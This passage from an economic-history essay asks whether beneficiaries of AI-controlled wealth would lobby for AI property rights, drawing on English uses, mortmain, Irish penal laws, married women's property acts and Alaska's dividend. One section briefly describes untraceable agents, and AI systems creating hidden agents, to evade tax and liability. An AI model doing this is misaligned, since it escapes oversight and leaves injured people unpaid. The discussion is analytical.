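| Token holders, at half | 2.5 | 3.65 | 4.65 |

The holders gain $1.15 million, and this time their half can be secure because a company with a human owner can sign an enforceable contract. They would prefer full repeal only if they expected to keep more than about 39% of the agent's income afterwards.

The sponsor's fee is $0.5 million lower than the nominee's was. But if the nominee's exposure to lawsuits had cost an average of $0.8 million a year, a nominee who became a sponsor would be $0.3 million better off. On that assumption, the human beneficiaries together gain $1.45 million from loosening and $0.95 million from repeal. Loosening also benefits both groups, so neither has a reason to fight the other.

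The lawsuits do not disappear, but when the agent does more damage than the company can pay for, the injured people bear the rest. They are scattered and most don't yet know they will be injured, whereas the benefits are concentrated. A lobby with these interests would ask for liability shields, permits and enforceable contracts, and would probably say it opposed AI personhood. If it succeeded, sponsors would have a business worth protecting, and full repeal might become harder to pass.

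The result depends on the size of the fee. If sponsors could charge $4 million because few of them held a licence, only $4.8 million would be left to share, and the holders would be slightly worse off than under the original rule. They might then prefer to risk repeal.

### Profiting without owning

Some people would rather have no legal connection to the AI system that makes them money. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan describes a creator who deliberately builds an untraceable agent, perhaps one that maintains itself from an anonymous crypto address. The creator secretly programs it to work for him or to send him its earnings. The tax authorities cannot find the income, and if the agent hurts somebody, it looks like an independent contractor outside his control. Fagan quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on the temptation to "renounce ownership, and enjoy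 its services tax-free".

In the example, this creator would pay no nominee, still lose $3 million to theft and bad contracts, and keep $7 million untaxed. Under the looser rules, he could own the agent openly, act as his own sponsor, and have $8.8 million before tax, or about $6.95 million after the 21% federal tax on US companies. Because the two final amounts are nearly equal, his choice would probably depend on liability, and the people with the most dangerous agents would have the most reason to hide their ownership.

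They would make poor lobbyists, since a campaign might expose the link they are hiding. Repeal wouldn't force them to reveal it. Fagan points out that an AI system with legal personality could evade tax and liability in the same way, by creating untraceable agents that secretly passed their earnings back to it.

He proposes giving every stray agent an owner who can pay tax and be held responsible for harm. If an untraceable agent sits on a server that only one firm uses, that firm would generally own it. If it runs in the cloud, the first person to decrypt it and take control would own it, much as a hunter comes to own a wild animal by catching it. If capturing an agent would cost more than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

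The finders would be a new kind of beneficiary, but they would be unlikely to support AI economic rights because their income would depend on AI systems being property that somebody can claim.

### The Alaska dividend

Small payments to many people can also produce a lobby, as happened in Alaska. The state invests part of its oil income in the Permanent Fund and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. The fund is worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced the dividend, meant it partly to protect the fund from politicians. He wrote in *Diapering the Devil* (2012) that he had wanted "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop them from raiding it.

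Hammond had already learned that people need to notice the money. An earlier programme gave Alaskans a $150 tax credit when the state doubled its tax on natural gas, and he found that almost nobody remembered it. He decided that next time he would give everyone a cheque. Most legislators strongly opposed the dividend, and he got it to a vote by threatening to call them back for a special session and strip their favourite projects from the budget. The public had also shown little interest, and recipients became militant only after the cheques arrived.

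Hammond's successor, Bill Sheffield, came within one vote of abolishing the dividend before concluding that this would be political suicide. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. According to OxPol, people sometimes call the dividend "the third rail of Alaska politics". It also has organised supporters. Anchorage Daily News' *Dividend is vital to protection of Alaska's Permanent Fund* (2017) sets out the aims of a group called the Permanent Fund Defenders.

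Hammond's best evidence is a comparison with another oil fund, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, which paid no dividends. Legislators borrowed from it repeatedly until it had shrunk from several billion dollars to about two billion, and when he wrote they had repaid nothing. Dividends weren't the only difference between the funds, because the constitution also required a public vote before anyone could spend the Permanent Fund's principal. But legislators were free to spend about half of the Permanent Fund's earnings, and by Hammond's account they had spent none of them. Fear of the dividend recipients explains that restraint better than the constitution does.

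The recipients have protected the fund better than they have protected their own payments. Nearly 600,000 people qualified for a dividend of $1,000 in 2026, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The legislature set the amount. The first equal dividend, more than forty years earlier, was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since.

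The dividend can still dominate an election. The Watson Institute's *What if we just give people money?* argues that the dividend allowed Mike Dunleavy to turn his race for governor into a vote on whether people wanted a bigger cheque. In June 2026 the former governor Bill Walker, who was running for the office again, proposed ending the programme with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). That would cost about $6 billion. The payment would be the sort of exit that Tullock's trap requires, with the state buying out the people who would otherwise block the change.

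Tokens could create defenders in this way, but today's tokens are badly designed for it. Alaska's recipients live in one state, vote there and get a yearly payment, and they cannot sell their right to it. Token owners may live anywhere, many tokens pay nothing, and an owner worried about a new law can sell within seconds. The sums would also have to be much larger. The $2.5 million that token holders receive in the example would give each of 600,000 people about $4 a year. Paying them $1,000 each on the same terms would take an agent, or a group of agents, with $24 billion.

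Tullock once suggested something close to a token for Alaska. Each citizen would get a transferable certificate for a fixed fraction of the state's future oil royalties. He liked the idea because it would give residents the full value at once and give newcomers no reason to move there for the money. The plan looks much weaker than Hammond's cheques as a way of creating political defenders, because many people would sell. The certificates could end up with a few investors who had plenty of money for lobbying but hardly any votes in Alaska.

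An AI company seeking political protection might therefore do better to pay every resident of one small state than to sell tokens worldwide. The residents would defend their payments, but they would support the AI agent's right to own property only if they trusted it to keep paying them once it had that right.

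## Land held through other people in England and Ireland

People were using nominees to get round property law more than six hundred years ago. English landowners did it to avoid feudal dues, and monasteries did it to escape limits on Church land. Irish Catholics did it later, because Parliament had banned them from buying land. The nominees seem to have done very little of the lobbying that followed. Landowners did more, first those who wanted to provide for their families and, much later, those who wanted to borrow money.

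### How the English use worked

In medieval England, a landowner generally could not leave land by will. It passed to his heir, usually the eldest son, who had to pay the feudal lord from whom the family held it. If the heir was under 21, the lord often also had wardship, which let him run the estate and keep the profits, apart from the child's upkeep, until the heir came of age. On an estate that made £100 a year, the wardship of a ten-year-old heir could cost the family about £1,100.

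A landowner could convey his land to a few friends, who promised to hold it for his benefit and to carry out his wishes after his death. Lawyers called this arrangement a use, and it was widespread by about 1375. The friends were nominees with no right to the profits. When the landowner died, they still owned the land, so nobody inherited it and his lord could not collect the payment due on an inheritance. The landowner could also tell them to pass some of the land to a daughter or a younger son. If they broke their promise, the Lord Chancellor would enforce it, which gave landowners much better protection than an AI agent has against a dishonest nominee.

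These landowners were free to own land in their own names but preferred not to, because owners owed dues. They most resemble the creator Fagan describes, who hides his link to an AI agent to escape tax and liability.

Uses might save a great landowner dues on the land he held from the king but lose him dues on land that others held from him. Only the king was always a lord and never a tenant, so uses lost him dues and saved him none.

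### From the Statute of Uses to the Statute of Wills

*The Origins of the Statute of Uses* (Capper, McCormick and Dawson, 2025) reconstructs Henry VIII's efforts to recover this revenue. A bill of about 1529, which would have made landowners register their uses, failed. Henry then bargained with the nobility, and by about January 1531, 30 of the 56 lay peers had signed an agreement. It would have let landowners leave two-thirds of their land by will, while the king kept his wardship over the other third. The House of Commons, where many lesser landowners sat, rejected the plan in March 1532. Edward Hall, a lawyer who was a member at the time, later wrote that the Commons should have accepted the king's offer or haggled over it.

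Henry had threatened to "search out the extremity of the law", and he got his chance when Lord Dacre died in September 1533, leaving land in the hands of nominees. Under heavy pressure from the Crown, the judges ruled in 1535 that nobody could dispose of such land by will. Anyone whose ownership depended on a will, even one made generations earlier, might now lose the land. Landowners needed a new law to protect them but had very little left to bargain with.

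The Statute of Uses (1536) automatically moved legal title from the nominee to the beneficiary. If three friends held a manor for Sir John, he became its legal owner, and feudal dues would again be owed when he died. Landowners disliked the statute because they had used nominees to escape the obligations of ownership. AI economic rights would similarly give an AI agent full legal ownership, and anyone who now uses an agent to escape tax or lawsuits would have the same reason to dislike a law that made the agent a registered, taxable owner.

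Later in 1536 a large rebellion, the Pilgrimage of Grace, broke out in the north of England. According to Tudor Times' *Landholding in Tudor England*, the rebels' petitions included a demand to repeal the Statute of Uses. But the list of demands in Tudor Times' *The Pilgrimage of Grace* begins with the suppression of Protestant heresies and goes on to the Pope, the succession and the restoration of the abbeys, so it would be wrong to call the rising a tax revolt. The king's commander promised the rebels a parliament at York to consider their grievances, and they went home. Henry crushed new risings early in 1537.

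Many of the gentry had supported the rebellion, and Tudor Times presents the Statute of Wills (1540) as one way Henry tried to win them back. Landowners who held land from the king by military service could now leave two-thirds of it by will, but still owed dues on the remaining third. In the example of the ten-year-old heir, the king would collect about £367 instead of £1,100. The landowners won this concession within four years of the Statute of Uses, but they could have had essentially the same terms without a hostile court ruling or a rebellion if the Commons had not turned them down in 1532.

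They were also a much stronger lobby than the beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth are likely to be. They already sat in Parliament, so they did not face Olson's problem of organising from nothing. The king had no standing army and relied on them to govern the counties. Their nominees were often friends and neighbours who might also have land held for them by others, so the nominees had little reason to defend a fee or oppose reform. The episode supports the idea that people who hold property through others will fight for the arrangement, but these people were powerful before they had nominees.

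The practice also survived the Statute of Uses, which did not cover some arrangements, such as land held by nominees with active duties. The modern trust grew out of such exceptions.

### An owner that never dies

English law was much less generous to the Church. Land given to a monastery passed into mortmain, or "dead hand". The feudal lord permanently lost his dues on it, because a monastery never died, was never under age and could not commit treason. Edward I banned such gifts by statute in 1279, and some donors then conveyed land to nominees who held it for a monastery's use. In 1391 Parliament extended the ban to this arrangement, and nominees who neither obtained a licence nor disposed of the land forfeited it. Lay landowners continued to hold their own land through friends until 1536.

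The opposition of lay landowners in Parliament explains the difference better than access to lawmakers does, since bishops and abbots also sat in the House of Lords. The landowners had their own uses to protect, but they were also lords, and whenever one of their tenants gave land to a monastery, they permanently lost dues, as did the king. The Church therefore faced opponents as well organised as it was.

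Licences also made the restriction easier to live with. A monastery that wanted a particular estate could usually pay the king for permission to acquire it. This cost less than campaigning to change the law, and it gave the Crown an income from keeping the law in place. Between 1536 and 1540, while lay landowners were winning back the power to make wills, Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, the Church institutions with the most to gain from repeal.

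The mortmain laws long outlived their original purpose. Parliament abolished the main feudal dues in 1660 but kept the mortmain restriction. In 1736 it voided most gifts of land to charity by will, largely to stop dying people from disinheriting their families. This gave heirs a reason to support the law that was unrelated to feudal lords. Parliament repealed the mortmain acts in 1960, 681 years after Edward's statute.

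Like a monastery, an AI agent with property rights might never die and leave an estate for anyone to inherit or tax. A treasury that relied on inheritance tax would therefore have a reason to oppose AI ownership, even if it had no view on whether machines deserve rights. The history of licences also shows that permits can reduce the pressure to repeal a restriction and help it last for centuries, which is a warning for token holders who hope that a few permits will lead to full repeal.

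### Catholic land in Ireland

The Irish Popery Acts imposed a financial disability in the full sense. They are the closest parallel to the AI case, but also the comparison that needs the most care. Irish Catholics were people, and the Acts wronged them. They made up perhaps three-quarters to four-fifths of the population, according to the Ulster Historical Foundation's *The Penal Laws*, and a Protestant parliament took away their rights because of their religion. Whether the law now wrongs AI systems is disputed, and the Irish case doesn't help to settle it. The two cases are alike in the position of the people through whom property is held.

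After a Protestant victory in the war of 1689–91, the Irish parliament set out to keep Catholics from regaining power, and land was the main source of power. Under the Act of 1704, as summarised in the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Statutes by Subject*, a Catholic could not buy land or lease it for more than 31 years. The rent on a lease had to be at least two-thirds of the land's improved yearly value, which limited the tenant's profit. When a Catholic landowner died, his sons had to divide the estate equally. If a man with 800 acres had four sons, and each of them had four sons, each grandson would inherit 50 acres. But if the eldest son became a Protestant, he could take the whole estate, subject to payments for the other children.

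Catholics soon found ways round the Act. A Protestant might own an estate on paper but owe a Catholic a yearly payment, secured on the land, worth about as much as the estate's income. Parliament declared annuities and private trusts of this kind void in *An Act for explaining and amending an Act* (1709), and complained in the preamble that people had "eluded" the earlier law with them.

The 1709 Act also gave Protestants a strong incentive to enforce the law themselves. Any Protestant who proved that a Catholic had acquired land illegally, or that someone held land in trust for a Catholic, could take over the Catholic's interest in it. These informers became known as discoverers. They could make a suspected nominee answer questions under oath, and only "known protestants" could try the case. Because the reward grew with the value of the property, the government didn't need inspectors to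 find violations.

Catholics had to trust their nominees, because a court would not enforce a secret trust that the law had declared void. A nominee who kept the rent had little to fear from the family he was cheating. If he sold the land to another Protestant who paid a fair price in good faith, the buyer's title was safe.

### Nominees, converts and discoverers

Some Protestants held land for Catholics even though this was illegal. Costello and Howlin (2021), in *Law and Religion in Ireland, 1700–1970*, describe Emma Lyons' study of the Lattins, a Catholic family in County Kildare. The Lattins disguised land purchases as debt enforcement and used Protestant trustees, although discoverers were likely to expose the arrangement. An older popular history, Library Ireland's *Penal Laws in Ireland*, repeats a Kerry landowner's account that Protestants had held his family's property in this way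 for several generations.

A family could also arrange for a friendly Protestant to act as the discoverer. He would sue before anyone hostile did, win a secure title through a court process meant to expose nominees, and quietly hold the land for the family.

Discoverers pursued even prominent people. In 1738 John English of Castletownsend complained that Francis Bernard, a judge, and his son had leased land to a Catholic named Matthew O'Shea, according to Durrus History's *Court Action 1738 by John English, Castletownsend, West Cork* (2014).

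It is hard to tell how much land Catholics kept through nominees. The Ulster Historical Foundation puts the share of Irish land still in Catholic hands in the 1770s at about 5%, while Durrus History, a local history blog, cites recent work suggesting that perhaps 25% remained under effective Catholic control. The two figures measure different things, and much of the gap could come from leases or from land that belonged to converts with Catholic relatives, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to nominees.

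Many families kept their land in other ways. Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Catholic inheritance under the penal laws in Ireland*, found that those who escaped the rule on dividing estates used loopholes in it and did not have to break the law. Others converted, at least on paper. The Court of Chancery registered 1,878 converts between 1702 and 1752, and another 2,177 by 1773. The poet Piaras Mac Gearailt, who conformed to save his small estate in County Cork, wrote that his children's weeping drove him to it. An AI system has no children who could lose their home, and it has no equivalent way to escape its legal disability.

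The nominees were poorly placed to lobby, because a Protestant who argued in public that he should be free to hold land for Catholics would invite people to ask whether he already did, and any of them could take him to court. It is also unclear how many nominees made money, since some acted out of friendship or family loyalty. Discoverers had a financial reason to want the Acts kept, but they were unpopular, and informing could be dangerous. In 1776 the judge Anthony Foster told a visitor that the popery laws were severe on paper but "never executed".

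### Protestant landowners who needed loans

Because Catholics could not buy land, many put their money into trade, and some became rich. Many Protestant landowners, by contrast, had plenty of land but were heavily in debt. The fifth Earl of Donegall, for instance, borrowed tens of thousands of pounds to buy and improve an English estate (Capper, McCormick and Dawson, *Land, Credit and the Constitution*, 2025).

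A mortgage would have suited both sides, but Catholics could not legally hold one, because it gave the lender an interest in land. Members of the Irish parliament tried repeatedly to change this between 1762 and 1774, including with bills in 1764, 1771 and 1773–74. They intended the change to help Protestant borrowers, among others. This is the best Irish evidence for the argument about AI, because it shows members of the protected group trying to loosen a restriction partly to get access to the excluded group's money.

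All the bills failed. Thomas LeHunt, a member of parliament, called the 1764 bill dangerous to the Protestant interest. James Caldwell, himself an improving landlord, made the more practical objection that a law meant to help Protestants borrow could put Catholics in possession of Protestant estates. If a borrower stopped paying, a creditor who won in court could use a writ called *elegit* to take half the borrower's land and keep it until the income had paid off the debt. A borrower who defaulted on a mortgage could in principle recover the land by paying what he owed, but Caldwell thought that a clever lender could make this so expensive that nobody would manage it.

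The lawyer G. E. Howard replied that Protestant land was safe because the courts had denied Catholics the use of *elegit* and foreclosure. He also thought a mortgage would make a rich Catholic less dangerous by tying up his money. If a rebellion came, "twenty battles might be fought before he could command a single shilling of it".

Landowners had reasons to take either side. They wanted a wide choice of lenders, but they did not want to owe a powerful creditor if they fell behind. Parliament considered the idea often enough to suggest that it had real support, though it is unclear how many landowners were in favor. Many members of parliament might have borrowed the money themselves, but fears about who would end up with the land outweighed the prospect of easier credit.

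The same conflict could arise over AI-controlled wealth. Firms and governments that wanted loans from rich AI agents might press for agents to have enforceable contracts, and they would probably be more respectable lobbyists than nominees or token holders. But their support might weaken if those contracts also let an agent seize a borrower's factory.

Parliament was more willing to make exceptions for particular projects. The historian Maureen Wall, quoted by Irish Waterways History, identified an early example in a 1768 act for improving navigation between Limerick and Killaloe. To encourage Catholics to invest, the act classed shares in the scheme as personal property, which discoverers could not claim. In 1772 Parliament extended this to all inland navigation companies and to insurance companies. That year it also let Catholics take long leases on bogs that they would drain and improve.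 The *City of Dublin Act 1775*, in the Irish Statute Book, similarly exempted people who lent money on mortgage under it.

These exceptions brought in Catholic money without giving Catholics much control over existing Protestant estates. Beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth might win similar exceptions first. A legislature that refused AI agents a general right to own property might still let them invest in a port or a power station that had trouble raising money elsewhere.

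### Why relief came in 1778 and 1782

The main restrictions on Catholic landholding ended within about four years. The Relief Act of 1778 let Catholics who took an oath of allegiance lease land for up to 999 years and ended the forced division of their estates among sons. The Act of 1782 let them buy land outright, except in parliamentary boroughs.

Protestant landowners stood to gain from both. A tenant would pay more for a lease that his grandchildren could inherit, and a landowner who had to sell would get a better price if Catholics could bid. Capper and colleagues think that the long argument over mortgages contributed to the change in 1778. But landowners had been short of credit for many years before that, and their need for it had not been enough to get a general mortgage bill for Catholics passed, so it can't easily explain why Parliament gave way when it did.

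War explains the timing better. Britain was fighting in America and needed soldiers, which Ireland's large Catholic population could supply. According to *Catholic Relief Acts (1771-1793)*, recent historians emphasise that the British government took the initiative because it wanted to recruit these men. The Catholic Committee, which campaigned for Catholics, also pressed for relief. Historians disagree about how far Protestant opinion had softened. Fear of a Catholic king returning had declined since the last Jacobite rising in 1745, but the execution of the priest Nicholas Sheehy in 1766 showed that anti-Catholic feeling could still be strong.

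Most likely, military need put relief on the agenda, Catholic campaigning helped keep it there, and the prospect of better rents and land prices made it easier for Protestant landowners to accept. Nominees probably played little part. If so, a lobby of people who profit from a restricted group can help with a reform that a government already wants, but may fail for years without government support.

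The British government also had to offer Catholics something because they could refuse to enlist, and many Irishmen had already gone to fight for France. A government that wants AI systems for a war can buy them from the companies that make them without giving the systems any rights.

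## Married women's property and the men who voted for it

The Irish parliament lifted its limits on Catholic landowners largely because Britain needed soldiers. Male legislators in the United States and England faced no comparable emergency when they gave married women the right to own property in the nineteenth century, in most places decades before women could vote. Women had a moral claim to these rights whatever men gained from them. The comparison with AI concerns only why people who can vote would lift a financial restriction on people who can't.

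### How coverture worked

Under English common law, which most American states inherited, an unmarried woman could own land, make contracts and write a will much as a man could. She lost these powers when she married, under a doctrine called coverture. Her money, belongings and wages became her husband's, and he could spend them or leave them to someone else. She kept the title to any land, but he managed it and took the income.

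If a father gave his daughter £5,000 outright, it became her husband's at the wedding. A wealthy father could avoid this by giving the money to trustees under a marriage settlement. They held it for her "separate use", as nominees had held land under the medieval use, and the courts of equity let her deal with it as if she were single. According to *Property Rights of Husband and Wife*, those courts also developed a "restraint on anticipation", which stopped her from signing the property away. But a settlement required formal and expensive documents. The University of Birmingham's *Bessie Rayner Parkes and The Married Women's Property Act* associates settlements with upper-class women, who accounted for about one marriage in ten.

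Legislatures dismantled coverture in stages, through laws usually known as Married Women's Property Acts.

| Year | Place | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | Mississippi | Wives could own property, but husbands still managed it |
| 1848 | New York | Wives could own and control property they brought to the marriage or received from others |
| 1860 | New York | Wives could keep their earnings |
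| 1870 | England | Wives could keep what they earned in their own work |
| 1882 | England | Wives could deal with their property much as single women could |

*Women's Liberation* (Doepke and Tertilt, 2009) starts its sequence of American reforms with Maine in 1844, perhaps because Mississippi's earlier act gave wives so little control. The English act of 1870, UK Parliament's *Act to amend the Law relating to the Property of Married Women*, covered a wife's wages and the money she made through literary, artistic or scientific skill. For women who were already married, the 1882 act covered only property they acquired after it took effect at the start of 1883. According to the textbook chapter *Married Women*, a woman who had married and acquired land before 1883 generally still needed her husband's agreement to sell it.

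### What a man gained as a father and grandfather

A husband had an obvious reason to keep coverture, since it gave him control of his wife's money. Doepke and Tertilt, who are economists, argue that he also had reasons to want other men's wives to have rights, and that these grew stronger as education became more valuable. In their model, each adult's welfare is

*U* = log *c* + σ log *s* + δ log *n* + γ*K*

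Here *c* is the person's own consumption, *s* is the spouse's, *n* is the number of children of each sex, and *K* is the average welfare of those children as adults. The weight σ is below 1, so people care less about their spouse's consumption than about their own. δ is the weight on having children, and γ is the weight on their welfare. The model assumes that γ is higher for mothers than for fathers. In the paper's numerical example, σ is 0.66, and γ is 0.45 for mothers and 0.40 for fathers.

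Under coverture the husband decides everything. With these numbers he takes about 60% of the couple's consumption. If the law gives them equal power, they take half each, so he loses about a sixth of his consumption and, as a husband, gets nothing in return.

As a father, a man would benefit from equal rights for wives. His married daughter lives on the smaller share of her household's resources, and equal rights would raise it. His married son would lose, but extra money matters more to whoever has less, so his children would be better off on average. Doepke and Tertilt doubt that this was enough to change the law, because men had always had daughters, yet wives had gone without rights for centuries.

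He also has an interest as a grandfather. Mothers in the model care more about their children's future than fathers do, so couples who decide jointly have fewer children and educate them more. A man cares about his daughter's welfare, which depends heavily on how her children do, so he wants his grandchildren to have more schooling than his son-in-law would choose.

The last gain comes through the marriage market. When a family educates its daughter, part of the benefit goes to her future husband and his parents. Each family ignores that benefit and so spends too little on education. A man would like other families to spend more, because his own children will marry into them. He can't arrange this by contract, since nobody knows which families those will be, but a law that strengthens every mother's position would have much the same effect.

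The value of all this depends on the return to education, θ in the model. If parents spend 1% more time educating a child, the child's skills rise by θ%. When θ is low, parents do not educate their children, and men normally keep coverture. When θ rises above a threshold, men vote to end it. In the numerical example, θ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 over eight generations. Parents start educating their children in the fourth generation, and men vote to end coverture in the sixth, when θ is about 0.54.

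The result is fairly sensitive to its assumptions. If mothers cared no more than fathers about their children's welfare, the return to education would make no difference to how men voted. Without the marriage-market effect, a high return would lead men to keep coverture. Men would want the law for the sake of their daughters and grandchildren, but they would rather the next generation passed it, so that their sons-in-law lost a husband's legal powers and they didn't. Only the marriage market gives them a reason to act immediately.

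The timing fits the model reasonably well. American primary school enrolment rose from under half of children in 1840 to nearly all by 1900, while the average number of births per woman fell from almost seven to about three and a half. There is less evidence that schooling became more profitable. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz reported that clerks earned 1.93 times as much as labourers in the 1830s and 2.5 times as much in 1895, but they thought the premium for skill had probably not risen by much.

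Supporters of reform talked about children. A New York merchant told a House of Commons committee in 1868 that women had become keener to educate their children since his state changed its law. But many speakers treated the reform as a remedy for a small number of wives with irresponsible husbands, whereas in the model every family is the same and every husband gives something up.

### Fathers' interests in the American data

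Fernández's *Women's rights and development* (2014) offers a simpler explanation that does not depend on schooling. Under coverture, a father who left money to his daughter mostly enriched his son-in-law. The gap between what sons and daughters got from an inheritance therefore grew with the family's wealth.

In an invented example, a wife gets £20 a year however rich her household is. A man with £100 a year keeps £80. His children's households will have £200 each, so his married son will keep £180 and his married daughter will get £20. A reform giving spouses equal rights would leave the man with £50 and each child with £100. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and he weighs his children's average welfare 80% as heavily as his own, he votes against reform. If every household's income doubles, reform would cut his own share from £180 to £100, but his children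 would get £200 each instead of £380 and £20, and he votes in favour. Having fewer children also makes him more likely to favour reform, because each child inherits more.

Fernández tested the theory on American states and territories at each census from 1850 to 1920, which gave her 356 observations. She recorded whether wives had the right both to control their own property and to keep their earnings. The number of states and territories that had granted both rose from 1 of 34 in 1850 to 11 of 46 in 1870, 31 of 46 in 1880 and 44 of 48 in 1920. Because many children died young, she measured family size by surviving children, using the number of white children aged 10 to 19 per white woman aged 20 to 39. She estimated how the chance of reform varied with family size, controlling for census year, wealth, legal system and whether the place was still a territory.

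States where families were smaller by one standard deviation, a typical difference between states, were about 12 percentage points more likely to reform. Controlling for lasting differences between states reduced the figure to about 6.5 points. Other economists had found that richer states reformed sooner, but this pattern disappeared after controlling for family size.

These are correlations, and she doesn't claim that small families caused the reforms. Anything that might explain family size, such as the growth of cities, could also have affected women's rights directly. The evidence that daughters influence how men vote is better. She cites Washington's study of the US Congress in 1997–98, which found that, among members with the same number of children, those with more daughters voted more liberally on women's issues.

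Fernández doubts the schooling explanation. She argues that if men wanted other families to educate their children, they could have made school compulsory and kept their power at home. Doepke and Tertilt had anticipated this objection, and argued that lessons at home and at school reinforce each other, so men would want both reforms. Fernández found no clear link between having a compulsory schooling law and having reformed wives' property rights. In another of her regressions, states that made schooling compulsory later were less likely to have reformed those rights. She counts both results against the theory, but the second looks like what the theory predicts.

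### Creditors, law codes and campaigners

Debt influenced the earliest Southern laws more than concern for daughters did. After the financial panic of 1837, Mississippi barred creditors from seizing a wife's property, including enslaved people, for her husband's debts. A Mississippi court had recently stopped a creditor of Betsy Love Allen's husband from seizing an enslaved person, because Allen was Chickasaw and Chickasaw law let wives own property.

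An indebted husband gained directly from a law like Mississippi's, since he could keep managing assets that his creditors could not touch. He resembles the beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth more closely than the fathers do. A sponsor in financial trouble might likewise want an AI agent to own the servers and the bank balance, as long as the sponsor still decided how to use them. But debt protection can't explain why later laws let wives control their property, sign contracts and keep their wages, changes that reduced their husbands' power.

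New York's 1848 act was also part of a wider movement to replace judge-made law with written codes. That movement may help explain why New York took up married women's property when it did, but it explains less about what the legislature decided, because a code could have preserved coverture just as easily.

Women had meanwhile been campaigning for years. Ernestine Rose began pressing for a New York law in 1836, and Paulina Wright Davis and Elizabeth Cady Stanton later joined her. In England, Barbara Leigh Smith Bodichon wrote in a pamphlet, excerpted in *Gender and Sexualities*, that the choice French law gave couples was a great improvement on English law.

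Doepke and Tertilt deliberately focus on why men granted rights and leave women's demand for them out of the model. Fernández comes closer to testing women's influence. She found almost no correlation between when states gave women the vote and when they reformed property law, and only five states gave women the vote before the reform. But suffrage dates are a poor measure of petitions and lobbying, so neither paper shows that campaigning was unimportant.

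Campaigners and self-interested men may well have needed each other. Fernández quotes the historian Elizabeth Warbasse, who concluded that New York's act was certain to pass only once conservatives decided it would benefit their own wives and daughters. Someone had to bring them the bill and persuade them of that.

### Whether trusts delayed reform

The men with the most power to change the law had less need of reform than other men, because they could already protect their daughters with a trust. *Rise Up Women* quotes the historian W. L. Burn's suggestion that this may have delayed legislation in England. The University of Birmingham goes further, saying that trusts served as an excuse to avoid broader reform. The *Law Amendment Journal* asked whether there was to be "one law for rich women and another law for poor women".

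The timing in England seems to support this. The Reform Act of 1867 raised the share of men who could vote from about 20% to about 40%, and the first property act followed three years later. But Doepke and Tertilt point out that Parliament began considering the property reform before the wider franchise took effect, and that the House of Commons elected in 1868 had much the same make-up as the one before it.

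Trusts also gave reformers a model. Rich wives had held separate property this way for generations, although opponents of reform said it would destroy marriage. New York's 1848 act let a wife hold gifts "to her sole and separate use", which is the language of a trust. In *Colvin v. Currier* (1856), a New York Supreme Court judge described how courts of equity had gradually relaxed the old rules, partly through marriage settlements. In *Woman as a Force in History*, Beard (1946) thought that women reformers had taken too bleak a view of the common law because they relied on the jurist William Blackstone's oversimplified account.

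Fernández's data don't settle whether trusts mostly delayed reform or prepared the way for it. Fourteen states had separate equity courts, and she found no clear difference between when they reformed and when other states did. The two effects may have cancelled out, or there may have been too few women with trusts for either to matter.

She did find that states with a milder general rule tended to reform later. Eight states, including California and Texas, followed French or Spanish tradition and treated what a couple acquired during marriage as joint property, although the husband controlled it. These states were about 64 percentage points less likely to have reformed than comparable common-law states. Her theory predicts this, because daughters in those states had less to gain. The estimate became much smaller and statistically insignificant when she allowed for lasting differences between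 states, but that test was weak because only three places had changed systems.

If only the largest token holders could afford a good private workaround for AI agents, the people best able to pay for a campaign would have little reason to seek a general change in the law. The workaround could also give legislators who later wanted such a change a tested model to follow.

### A gain that most voters shared

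Married women's property is a poor example of concentrated benefits. In both models, the men who gained were ordinary fathers, who made up much of the electorate, so they did not face Olson's problem of organising a lobby. The same men also bore the losses, as husbands. The beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth are few, and much of the loss from AI economic rights could fall on other people. For these beneficiaries to be in the fathers' position, most households would need a stake in what AI agents earn, as most households in Alaska have in the oil fund.

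Firms might be a closer parallel to the men who voted for married women's property rights. A man in Doepke and Tertilt's model wants rights for other men's wives but not for his own. A firm could similarly want the agents it trades with to be able to sign contracts and pay damages, while keeping its own agents as property. If enough firms wanted this, they might support a general law that none of them would have chosen for its own agents. Fathers accepted less control over their wives partly because they cared about their daughters. Firms have no such tie to AI agents, so they would probably support the law only if they expected the gains from safer trade to outweigh the loss of control.

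## How US states dropped limits on companies and family trusts

A US business or family that dislikes its own state's law can often choose another state's without moving there. Companies did this in the 1890s to escape limits on their size and on what they could own. Wealthy families have done it since the late 1980s to escape a limit on how long a trust can last. Legislatures across the country then dropped rules they had kept for generations. A lobby for AI-controlled wealth might have the same option, and it would not need to win over Congress or national opinion if one small state passed the law it wanted.

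### What companies could not do

In 1931 Florida began charging chain stores higher licence fees than independent shops, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of the law in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could charge companies for the privilege of existing because it could refuse them that privilege altogether. He included a short history of American company law to show how much the states had once refused.

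For much of the nineteenth century, every state capped a business company's capital. New York's cap was at first $100,000 for some businesses and $50,000 for others, and Massachusetts capped some companies at $5,000. Most states allowed companies only for listed purposes, such as mining or banking, and company charters usually expired after 20, 30 or 50 years. A company generally could not own shares in another company. According to Brandeis, lawmakers feared monopoly and, because a company might last forever, harms like those of mortmain, the permanent ownership of land by institutions such as the church.

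These limits were milder than a financial disability, because companies could already own property and sue. But they restricted an artificial owner for fear of what it might become, and some people want to restrict AI systems for a similar reason.

Big business especially wanted to escape the ban on owning shares in other companies, which stopped one company from controlling its rivals. In 1882 the owners of Standard Oil got around it by transferring their shares in dozens of companies to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business and passed on the profits. Antitrust law is named after trusts like this. But in 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust, and other states could have challenged it too. A single company with a clear legal right to own the others would be much safer, and New Jersey law already allowed one.

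### New Jersey's trade in charters

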